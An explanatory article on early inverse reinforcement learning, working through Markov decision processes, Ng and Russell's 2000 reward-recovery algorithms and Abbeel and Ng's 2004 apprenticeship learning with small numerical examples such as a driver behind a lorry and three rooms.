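# Early inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward function and then planning with it

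## Reward functions, planning and the inverse question

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from someone's behavior what they are trying to achieve and expressing it as a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number for how desirable it is. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward function and learns to behave in a way that collects as much reward as it can. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. Between 2000 and 2004, Russell, Andrew Ng and Pieter Abbeel published methods for solving it and for using the solution to teach machines by demonstration.

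From about 2014, researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI described a similar plan for human values: find out what people want, then have a machine maximise it. The best known early IRL method, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, alternated between guessing a reward and planning with it, though people often describe the early methods as doing each step once, in that order. Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee that holds even if the method never finds the right reward. Explaining how this is possible requires some background, most of it older than IRL.

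### A driver behind a lorry

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes someone making a sequence of choices where outcomes depend partly on chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

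A driver stuck behind a slow lorry provides a simple example. There are three states: behind the lorry, on a clear road, and wrecked. Behind the lorry, the driver can hang back and stay in that state, or overtake. On a dry road, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a wreck with probability 0.1, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. The clear road and the wreck are both permanent states. In each time step, the reward is 0 behind the lorry, 1 on the clear road and −5 in the wreck.

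A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. To compare policies we add up the rewards they bring, and since the process never ends, the plain sum may be infinite. Discounting deals with that: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. The value of a policy π from a state s is then the expected discounted total:

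V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and following π

A clear road for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a wreck for ever is worth −50.

The Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replace the infinite sum with a relation between neighbouring states. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of wherever the next action leads. For a fixed policy, that action is the one the policy picks. For the best possible policy, it is whichever action makes the average highest:

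V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

Behind the lorry, overtaking is worth 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50)) = 3.6. Hanging back for ever is worth 0, so the best policy is to overtake.

With three states, one can do this by hand. For larger problems, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the standard methods. The simplest starts with any guess at V, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. The equation has exactly one solution, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most γ, so progress is slow when γ is close to 1. Policy iteration, which dates from 1960, solves a set of linear equations to find the value of the current policy, then switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes.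 It needs few rounds, but the computation in each grows with the cube of the number of states. The number of states is usually the main difficulty, since six continuous quantities with a hundred grid points each produce a trillion states.

When a problem is too large for this, or nobody can write down the transition probabilities, reinforcement learning estimates the values by trial and error, with the real world or a simulator supplying the next state. Rawat and Rust point out that most successful recent applications rely on a simulator, because learning by trial and error in the real world is slow and early mistakes can hurt people. Here, "planning" refers to all these procedures, which take a reward function and compute a policy that maximises expected total reward.

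### The question turned round

That is the forward problem, which takes a reward function and finds an optimal policy. If the penalty for a wreck is c instead of 5, overtaking is worth 0.9 × (9 − c), so the driver should overtake when c is below 9 and hang back when it is above 9.

In the inverse problem, we watch the driver overtake and try to infer c. We can conclude only that c is less than 9, and even that assumes the driver knows the odds, chooses well, and values the other two states at 0 and 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data as a fixed log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. Such a log might come from workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments or pilots flying helicopters. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines the task as finding the reward function that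 best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward function. Much of the later literature consists of different ways to make "best explains" precise.

Russell posed the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). The encyclopedia entry *Apprenticeship learning* reproduces his statement of it. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. In this statement, Russell assumes that the agent is optimising something, and he does not mention a machine that then acts on the reward function.

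One motive for IRL was scientific. A biologist who models a foraging bee as a maximiser of reward has to guess what the bee maximises, and Arora and Doshi report that Russell saw IRL as a source of computational models of animals and people, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. The bibliography of Russell's abstract is consistent with this, as it includes studies of why horses change gait and how bees forage under uncertainty. The other motive was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) repeats both motives and also works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

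Others had asked the inverse question long before. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the problem's constraints, looked for the criterion that leads to that policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman asked for all the performance measures that make a given control law optimal. He fully solved the case of linear dynamics, a linear control law, a quadratic cost and a single control variable. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces the field of inverse optimal control to that work. In economics, Thomas Sargent estimated firms' dynamic demand for labour in 1978, and in 1987 John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*, Zurcher decided each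 month, for each bus, whether to keep the engine with routine maintenance or pay a large one-off sum to replace it. To find the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising, Rust tried different values for the unknown costs, solved the whole planning problem for each, and kept the values that made Zurcher's recorded choices most probable.

Economists had inferred rewards from choices in an MDP before Russell and Ng did, and Russell's 1998 bibliography lists both Sargent and Rust. Russell and Ng mainly introduced a new use for the inferred rewards. Economists want to know how people would respond to a change in circumstances, such as a new tax, while Russell and Ng wanted a reward function that a machine could plan with to do the task itself. The two fields developed separately for years with different vocabularies, but Kang proves that a standard version of the economists' model and a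 later, widely used version of IRL imply exactly the same choices.

### Why not just copy the actions?

The more obvious way to make a machine drive like an expert is to record what the expert does and train the machine to do the same. Abbeel and Ng therefore had to explain why they also wanted the reward function.

A highway driver balances a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence. They acknowledged that the true reward may be easy to state in English, suggesting "personal happiness" as an example, but a planner needs it as a function of the states of the problem. Engineers usually adjusted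 the weights by hand until the machine behaved acceptably. From their own work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry, Abbeel and Ng judged the difficulty of specifying rewards by hand to be a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning.

Arora and Doshi give an example of how a hand-designed reward function can go wrong. A car has to merge into motorway traffic, and the designer gives +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the car and the traffic, and −1 for one that increases it. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms for those and then balance all the terms against one another.

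Avoiding hand-tuning is a reason to learn from demonstrations, but it does not explain why one should learn rewards instead of actions. Most earlier work on apprenticeship learning learned the actions directly, an approach called behavioural cloning. It treats the expert's record as labelled examples, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and fits a mapping from states to actions. An early example from 1989 was ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. Behavioural cloning does not need a reward function, planning or a model of how the world responds.

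Behavioural cloning is weak in states where nobody watched the expert. A clone that steers slightly worse than a human drifts towards the edge of the lane, where it has no examples to follow because the human never went there. It then does something arbitrary and drifts further. One remedy is to let the clone drive, ask the expert what they would have done at each point along its path, and retrain on the answers, but this requires an available expert and repeated retraining. Replaying the expert's whole path is no better on a motorway, as Abbeel and Ng note, because the traffic is different every time.

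In their grid-world experiment, an agent on a grid of 128 by 128 cells can try to move in four directions, but 30 per cent of moves fail and send it somewhere at random. One method they test, "mimic the expert", takes the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert and a random action everywhere else. It needed far more demonstrations than their reward-based method to come near the expert's performance. There are 16,384 cells in which to observe an action, whereas the reward function consists of 64 numbers, one for each square block of cells, and most of those are zero.

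The comparison somewhat favors the method that learns a reward. Abbeel and Ng gave it the transition probabilities and the exact blocks within which the true reward was constant, and the mimic could use neither. The results suggest that a learner who already knows how the world works, and roughly what sort of thing the expert cares about, can get much more out of a few demonstrations by inferring what the expert wants than by copying the expert's actions.

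### The premise about reward

Abbeel and Ng write in their introduction that all of reinforcement learning rests on a "presupposition" that a reward function is a more "succinct, robust, and transferable" way to define a task than a policy or a value function. They say it therefore seems natural to learn the reward. "Presupposition" is accurate, because they do not derive the claim from anything. Their experiments also never test a learned reward in an environment that works differently from the one in which the expert gave the demonstrations.

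The driver behind the lorry shows why people find the claim attractive. Suppose rain means that overtaking now succeeds with probability 0.7 and ends in a wreck with probability 0.3. A clone trained on dry roads has learned to overtake when behind a lorry, so it still overtakes. The rain doesn't change the driver's reward function. A planner that has this function and the new odds calculates that overtaking is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50)) = −7.2, so it stays behind the lorry, as the driver would. Arora and Doshi attribute to Russell the argument that a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies.

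Economists prefer structural models, which estimate people's preferences, to statistical summaries of what people did, because preferences can be used to predict behaviour under policies that have not been tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what people would do if it were lower. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions.

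However, the argument from the rain depends on having the right reward. A penalty of 1 for a wreck explains overtaking on a dry road just as well as a penalty of 5, but a planner using a penalty of 1 would overtake in the wet.

A reward function is more succinct than a policy only under some conditions. Ng and Russell, as Rawat and Rust quote them, said only that it "often" gives a more parsimonious description of behaviour. The grid's reward function needs 64 numbers, compared with 16,384 actions for the policy, because someone had already divided the grid into 64 blocks. If every combination of state and action has a separate reward, which Abbeel and Ng mention as the fully general case, the reward function is longer than the policy. Getting behaviour from a reward function also requires a model or simulator of the world and enough computation to plan.

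The field as a whole has not settled on rewards either. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a recent shift in robotics towards models that learn to map sensor readings directly to actions, sometimes from internet-scale data. With that much data, the unseen states that caused problems for early cloning become rarer but do not disappear.

### What the two steps need

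The early IRL methods required, among other things, a model of the environment. Russell's statement of the problem includes one, and Abbeel and Ng start from an MDP missing only its reward function. Some later work, such as *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, distinguishes IRL from inverse optimal control on the grounds that IRL works without the system's dynamics, but that distinction does not fit the work of 1998 to 2004.

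They also needed a list of features: measurable properties of a state that the expert might care about, such as whether the car has just hit another or which lane it is in. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

where each φ is a feature and each w its weight. The designer chooses the features and the method looks only for the weights. If the expert cares about something that is not on the list and that the listed features do not track, no choice of weights can express it.

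Finally, the usual assumption is that the expert acts optimally or nearly so, according to Parr (2024) in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lecture slides on Ng and Russell's paper. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding". But they judge the learner against the expert's own performance, so the standard is low if the expert is poor.

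With those in hand, the recover-then-plan structure comes to this:

1. Recover: from a known or simulated world without its reward function, a list of features and the recorded behaviour of a competent expert, infer a reward function.
2. Plan: from that reward function, the same features and a known or simulated world, compute a policy that maximises expected total reward.

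## Recovering a reward from a known policy: Ng and Russell, 2000

The recovery step is easiest to study when the learner has perfect evidence. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* first treats a case with finitely many states, where the learner knows every transition probability and what the expert would do in every state, including states the expert never enters. The expert acts optimally, and the learner doesn't know only the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit this evidence. There are always infinitely many, so they also proposed ways of choosing one.

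### When a policy is optimal

Suppose the expert takes the same action, a₁, in every state. As Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, this loses no generality, because one can relabel the actions in each state so that "a₁" means whatever the expert does there. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let Pₐ be the corresponding table for some other action a, and let R be the column vector of unknown rewards, one per state.

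The value of always taking a₁ comes from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which in this notation is V = R + γP₁V. That is one linear equation per state, and solving them together gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the infinite sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so the number in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted count of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s. Multiplying by R attaches a reward to each visit.

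A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it pays. In other words, there is no state where the expert would gain by taking some other action once and then going back to a₁ for ever. Policy iteration relies on the same fact, since it stops when no state has a better action. The value of taking action a once in state s and then reverting to the policy is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

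When we compare Q(s, a₁) with Q(s, a), the term R(s) appears on both sides and cancels, and γ is a common positive factor. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, what remains is P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's theorem. Always taking a₁ is optimal if and only if

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry, for every action a other than a₁

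From right to left, R holds the rewards, the inverse turns them into long-run values, and P₁ − Pₐ compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. Each entry is how much more the next state is worth, on average, after a₁ than after a. If every entry is strictly positive, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. If an entry is zero, the two actions are equally good in that state.

With N states and k actions there are N(k − 1) inequalities, in which the unknown rewards are multiplied only by known numbers. A 5 by 5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵ possible policies, about a million billion, but only 75 inequalities. Finding rewards that satisfy them doesn't require solving a planning problem.

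For the driver behind the lorry, a₁ is overtaking and the only alternative is hanging back. The theorem gives the single condition 0.9 × R(clear road) + 0.1 × R(wreck) ≥ R(behind the lorry). With rewards of 1, −c and 0, this becomes 0.9 − 0.1c ≥ 0, so c is at most 9, the same limit as before.

### Three rooms

Now suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C. At each time step a person can walk to any room or stay put, and an expert always goes to B. Let γ be 0.9 again. An expert who starts in B collects R_B at every step, so V(B) = 10R_B. One who starts in A collects R_A once and then R_B at every later step, so V(A) = R_A + 9R_B. Similarly, V(C) = R_C + 9R_B.

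Every row of P₁ leads to B, and every row of the table for "go to A" leads to A. The entry for that alternative is therefore V(B) − V(A) = R_B − R_A, whichever room the expert is standing in. "Go to C" gives R_B − R_C in the same way. The six inequalities reduce to two:

R_B ≥ R_A and R_B ≥ R_C

So even if we know the expert's full policy without error, we can infer only that no room has a higher reward than B. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a third of possible reward functions meet this condition. They include (0, 1, 0), where the numbers are the rewards for A, B and C in order; (0.9, 1, −1), where A is nearly as good as B and C is terrible; and (0, 0, 0).

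The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal in every problem, because all actions then earn the same. Ng and Russell used the word "degeneracy" to mean that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this set, within fixed limits on the rewards, as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. They also prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, does not change which policies are optimal in any environment. They treat those differences as a choice of units, like dollars or cents. The difference between (0, 1, 0) and (0.9, 1, −1) is more serious, because the two describe people with different tastes.

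### Choosing one reward with a linear program

To get a single answer, Ng and Russell added what they called "natural heuristics". The main one favours rewards that separate the expert's policy as clearly as possible from inferior ones. For each state, take the gap between the expert's action and the next-best action, then add up the gaps over all states. A second heuristic favours simple rewards, with small numbers and many zeros, by subtracting a penalty λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute sizes. Without a limit on the rewards the gap could grow for ever, so each reward must also lie between −R_max and R_max. Fischer, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a student survey of the early methods, gives the resulting problem:

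maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the theorem's inequalities and |Rᵢ| ≤ R_max. Here P₁(i) is the row of P₁ for state i, and ‖R‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. After a standard rewriting this is a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly and without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

In the three rooms, with R_max = 1, the quantity to maximise is

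3 × min(R_B − R_A, R_B − R_C) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B| + |R_C|)

Starting from all zeros, raising R_B by 0.1 widens the gap by 0.1 in each of three rooms, which gains 0.3 and costs 0.1λ. It pays when λ is below 3. Lowering R_A alone gains nothing, because C is then the next-best room and its gap has not changed. Lowering both R_A and R_C by 0.1 gains 0.3 and costs 0.2λ, which pays when λ is below 1.5. The program therefore has these solutions:

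| Penalty λ | Reward for A, B, C | Optimal behaviour under that reward |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | −1, 1, −1 | go to B |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 0, 1, 0 | go to B |
| above 3 | 0, 0, 0 | anything |

Measuring the gaps in Q-values, which carry an extra factor of γ, changes the thresholds to 1.35 and 2.7 but not the solutions.

Under the first reward the expert dislikes A and C, and under the second the expert is indifferent to them. The expert did the same thing in all three rows, so the analyst's choice of λ determines which reward is recovered. An expert whose true reward is (0.9, 1, −1) would also produce exactly this table. Recovering the wrong reward for that expert is harmless while B is open, but it would matter if someone closed B.

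Ng and Russell suggested setting λ just below the value at which the reward becomes zero everywhere, since that gives the simplest nonzero reward. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for this critical value, which is 3 for the three rooms. They write that in practice people usually find it by repeatedly halving an interval. The bound R_max affects only the scale of the reward, so doubling it turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 2, 0).

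Both heuristics are reasonable ways to break ties, but neither is based on evidence about the expert. A large gap means that every departure from the expert's policy loses a lot of reward, but real experts often choose between nearly equal options. A simple reward function is easier to read, but people may have complicated tastes. According to The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans* (2018), Ng and Russell noted that other useful heuristics might exist.

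Later researchers kept the inequalities and changed the rule for choosing among the solutions. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, start from a prior guess about the rewards and choose the solution closest to it, giving more weight to the parts of the guess they are more confident in. Suppose we guess (1, 0, 0) for the three rooms, expecting A to be the attractive one, with equal confidence in each number. The closest reward that satisfies the inequalities is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which makes A exactly as good as B. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead maximises the difference in total reward between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that picks actions at random. In the three rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1, that rule gives (−1, 1, −1), a different reward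 for the same behaviour.

### Rewards built from features

The first algorithm needs one unknown per state, so it cannot handle states that vary continuously, such as a position and a velocity. For such problems Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, φ₁ to φ_d, and searched only for the weights α₁ to α_d, each between −1 and 1. The problem stays linear because value is linear in reward. If Vᵢ is the value of the expert's policy when φᵢ alone is the reward, then the policy's value under the weighted sum is α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + α_dV_d. One can compute each Vᵢ once, before choosing any weights. The theorem's condition then requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after a₁ as after any other action.

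This creates two difficulties. The first is that there are now infinitely many states, and so infinitely many inequalities. Ng and Russell therefore checked only a large finite sample of states. The second is that the features may be too crude for any weights except all zeros to make the expert's policy optimal in every sampled state. Strict constraints would then force the useless all-zero answer, so they allowed violations but penalized them. If a₁ beats the next-best action by x in some state, the program's objective increases by x, and if a₁ falls short by x, the objective decreases by 2x. The factor 2 was a heuristic choice, according to Fischer.

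The second algorithm therefore loses part of the theorem's guarantee. The first algorithm always returns a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, even if that reward is trivial. When the second algorithm represents the reward with features, the expert's policy may be suboptimal in some states under the reward it returns, and the algorithm doesn't check states outside its sample. A planner that uses this reward may then behave differently from the expert, even in the original environment.

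### Trajectories, and a planner inside the search

The first two algorithms assume that the expert's entire policy is known. Usually there is only a record of what the expert did on some occasions. Ng and Russell called this the "more realistic case", and their third algorithm addresses it.

With only a record, the learner cannot check for profitable deviations state by state, because it doesn't know what the expert would do in most states. The third algorithm compares whole policies by their value from a fixed starting state s₀. For each feature, the learner adds up the discounted amounts along a recorded trajectory,

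φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …

and averages over trajectories. Weighting these averages by α gives an estimate of what the expert's behaviour is worth under any candidate reward. The learner can do the same for a policy of its own by running it in a simulator.

The right reward should make the expert's total at least as high as that of every other policy, but there are far too many policies to list. The algorithm builds up a list of rivals as it goes:

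1. Start with one randomly chosen policy as the only rival.
2. Choose weights that maximise the sum, over all rivals so far, of the expert's estimated value minus the rival's. Negative differences count double, as before.
3. Give the resulting reward function to a planner and compute an optimal policy for it.
4. Add that policy to the list of rivals and return to step 2, until the reward function is satisfactory.

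In the three-room example, let each room be a feature and let every policy start in A. The expert spends one step in A and the rest in B, so its discounted totals for A, B and C are 1, 9 and 0. Suppose the first rival policy stays in A forever, with totals 10, 0 and 0. The difference in value is 9(α_B − α_A), which is largest at α_B = 1 and α_A = −1. The weight for C does not affect this difference, so it can be anything. Suppose the software returns 1. The planner then receives the reward (−1, 1, 1), under which B and C are equally good, and it happens to return a policy that goes to C.

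That policy becomes the second rival, with totals 1, 0 and 9. The sum of the differences is now 9(2α_B − α_A − α_C), which is largest at (−1, 1, −1). With this reward, the planner goes to B, as the expert does, so no further correction is needed.

The expert's record and the first rival gave no reason to lower the reward for C. A reason appeared only when the planner optimised a provisional reward and produced behaviour the expert would not choose. Planning is therefore part of how the learner finds the reward in the third algorithm. Only the first two algorithms of 2000 fit the usual description of the early methods, in which a learner recovers a reward once and then plans with it.

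This makes the third algorithm computationally demanding, since each round requires solving a complete planning problem and running new simulations of the resulting policy. Parr calls it "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step. It also lacks a proper stopping rule. In Fischer's account the loop runs until the reward is satisfactory, and in The Gradient's it runs for a large number of rounds. Neither account gives a bound on the number of rounds or the quality of the result. Abbeel and Ng gave such bounds in 2004 for a similar loop, which chooses weights by the smallest of the differences instead of their sum.

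### The experiments

Ng and Russell tried the three algorithms on three small problems whose true rewards they had written themselves. They tested the first on a 5 by 5 grid. The programmer Shaz-5, who later reimplemented all three tests, describes the set-up in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The agent starts in the lower left square and heads for the upper right one, where it stays. It can move in the four compass directions, but with probability 0.3 it moves in a random direction instead. Only one square carries a reward. Shaz-5 found that the recovered reward was close to the true one. Plots from the original paper, reproduced in The Gradient, show the estimated reward becoming simpler as λ grows.

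The second test was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top. The project page *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car* describes Ng and Russell's setup. They divided the states into a 120 by 120 grid to obtain a model and used a sample of 5,000 states in the linear program. The reward was a sum of 26 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps along the track, so it could depend on the car's position but not its velocity. Shaz-5 reports that the algorithm's reward captures the structure of the true one.

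The third test used a continuous version of the grid, and the algorithm learned only from sampled trajectories. The agent moved around a unit square in noisy steps of 0.2, and the true reward was 1 in a small square at the upper right corner and 0 elsewhere. The features were two-dimensional Gaussian bumps. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable.

These tests showed that the algorithms work on problems of this size, but they are weaker evidence that the heuristics find what an expert values. In the 5 by 5 grid, the true reward was zero in all but one square, and the penalty λ favours rewards of that kind. In the mountain car, Ng and Russell left speed out of the reward, which ruled out many wrong answers. They could do this safely because they already knew the true reward.

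Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test of the first algorithm on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions, including staying put, and a 10 per cent chance of a random move. They set λ to 2 and R_max to 100, and their software solved the problem in 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85, on a measure that is 1 for rewards that differ only in scale and around 0 for unrelated ones. The policy they planned with the recovered reward chose the same action as the expert in 94 per cent of squares.

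Ties can explain the remaining 6 per cent, about 15 squares. The program accepts only rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, but the theorem allows other policies to be equally good. If the recovered reward makes two actions equally good in some square, a planner may pick the one the expert did not. So even with a perfect model and the complete policy of an optimal expert, planning with the recovered reward may not reproduce the expert's behaviour.

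### Imperfect experts and imperfect models

Ng and Russell made weaker claims about the particular reward their algorithms return than about reward functions in general. By the theorem, the first algorithm's reward is consistent with what the expert did. The heuristics, according to the abstract, "attempt to pick" a reward that sets the expert's policy apart from others. They did not prove that this reward is the expert's own or close to it, or that a machine planning with it in a changed environment would do what the expert wants.

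They also left open how to handle experts who make mistakes, which The Gradient reports they named as an important problem for later work. The theorem assumes that every action the expert takes is optimal. Suppose the expert in the three rooms goes from A to B and stays in B, but mistakenly stays in C when it is there. Staying in C is optimal only if V(C) is at least V(B), and going to B from the other rooms is optimal only if V(B) is at least V(C). Both conditions hold only if B and C have equal rewards. Every gap in the linear program is then zero, so any positive λ produces the all-zero reward, which no longer distinguishes B from the other rooms.

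The same thing happens with an expert who makes no mistakes but has more than one aim. A night watchman wants to keep an eye on rooms A and B, so he walks back and forth between them and goes to A whenever he is in C. A reward that depends only on the current room cannot represent this. The inequalities again force a tie, this time between A and B, and the program again returns zeros. Zhu and colleagues considered such cases, including animals in behavioural experiments that pursue one subgoal after another. They divide the record wherever the subgoal changes and fit a separate reward to each stretch, which requires a way to find the changes.

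The linear program of 2000 can also fail when the transition probabilities are estimated from data. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on random problems with five states and five actions, and on others with seven of each. They ran the linear program on the estimated probabilities, then checked whether the expert's policy was optimal for the resulting reward under the true ones. The linear program often failed this check. With enough data, their own method, which requires a minimum gap in every state, passed almost every time, far more often than the linear program.

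A likely reason is that the linear program maximises the sum of the gaps. Its solution can have a gap of zero in one state in exchange for a larger gap elsewhere, and where the gap is zero, a slight error in the probabilities can make the expert's action look wrong. The problems were tiny and had a discount factor of 0.1, so little beyond the next step counted. Komanduru and Honorio also chose only problems in which some reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than every alternative. They show that if the best available reward leaves a tie, no finite amount of data can guarantee a reward that passes the theorem's test under the true probabilities.

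## Planning inside the learning loop: Abbeel and Ng, 2004

Abbeel and Ng changed the goal. Their learner looks for a policy that collects about as much reward as the expert does under the expert's own reward function, and it can succeed without identifying that function. This change let them prove how long their loop would run and how good its result would be, which Ng and Russell had not done for their own loop.

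### Totals in place of rewards

Write φ(s) for the list of features of state s, each between 0 and 1, and w for the list of weights, so that the reward is w · φ(s). The value of a policy π, averaged over the possible starting states, is then

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The weights can be moved outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, μ(π), is a vector that lists the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. Abbeel and Ng call these numbers the policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, find the name "somewhat misleading" because it leaves out that the values are discounted and added up over time.

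The example of the driver behind the lorry has two features, being on a clear road and being in a wreck. With γ at 0.9, a driver who overtakes reaches the clear road one step later with probability 0.9 and stays there, so the discounted total for that feature is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The total for the wreck is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. With weights of 1 and −5, overtaking is worth 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6, as before. If the weight on the wreck is −1 instead, overtaking is worth 7.2. The totals depend on the policy and the road but not on the reward, so they only need to be measured once to calculate the policy's value under any weights.

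Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value under every reward function that these features can express. A learner that matches the expert's totals does as well as the expert, even if it never identifies the expert's weights. Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's totals from recorded trajectories, as in Ng and Russell's third algorithm.

An approximate match is good enough. Write μ_E for the expert's totals and w* for the expert's true weights, and suppose the learner has a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of μ_E. Then

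|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w* · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary length. The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality: multiplying two vectors together in this way never gives more than the product of their lengths. The last step uses an assumption about scale. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the true weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1 and also keeps the length of w* at or below 1.

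The only weights in this derivation are the expert's, not any the learner might have guessed, and it uses only their length.

The bound also applies whether the apprentice does better or worse than the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that an apprentice who matches an expert's totals will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". Paul Christiano therefore classifies the method as imitation in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*.

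### The loop

The task is now to find a policy whose totals are close to μ_E. No direct formula turns a list of totals into a policy, so Abbeel and Ng use planning as their means of search, in a loop much like Ng and Russell's:

1. Pick any policy and measure its totals.
2. Choose weights w, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. The margin counts only the closest rival: it is the smallest of the differences w · (μ_E − μ(πⱼ)).
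3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise plan: compute an optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s).
5. Measure the new policy's totals, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng describe step 2 as an attempt to guess the expert's reward function. In step 4, the planner tests the guess by looking for a policy that does as well as the expert under the guessed reward. If such a policy exists, the planner will find it, and the learner then needs a different guess.

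Step 2 limits the length of w, so it is a quadratic program rather than a linear one like those in the 2000 paper. It is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert's point μ_E, and the other contains the points of all the policies found so far.

When the loop stops, for any weights of length 1 or less, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert's performance. This includes the expert's true weights, but the learner does not know them, and different weights may favour different policies, so it cannot tell which policy that is.

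Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose a policy from the list. A person can look at the policies and pick an acceptable one. With k features, this never requires looking at more than k + 1 policies, because any point reachable by mixing a longer list is also reachable by mixing some k + 1 of its members. Alternatively, the learner can compute the mixing proportions that bring the average totals closest to μ_E, then draw one policy at random in those proportions before the first step and follow it throughout. The average totals of this mixed policy are within ε of the expert's, so the Cauchy-Schwarz bound applies to it.

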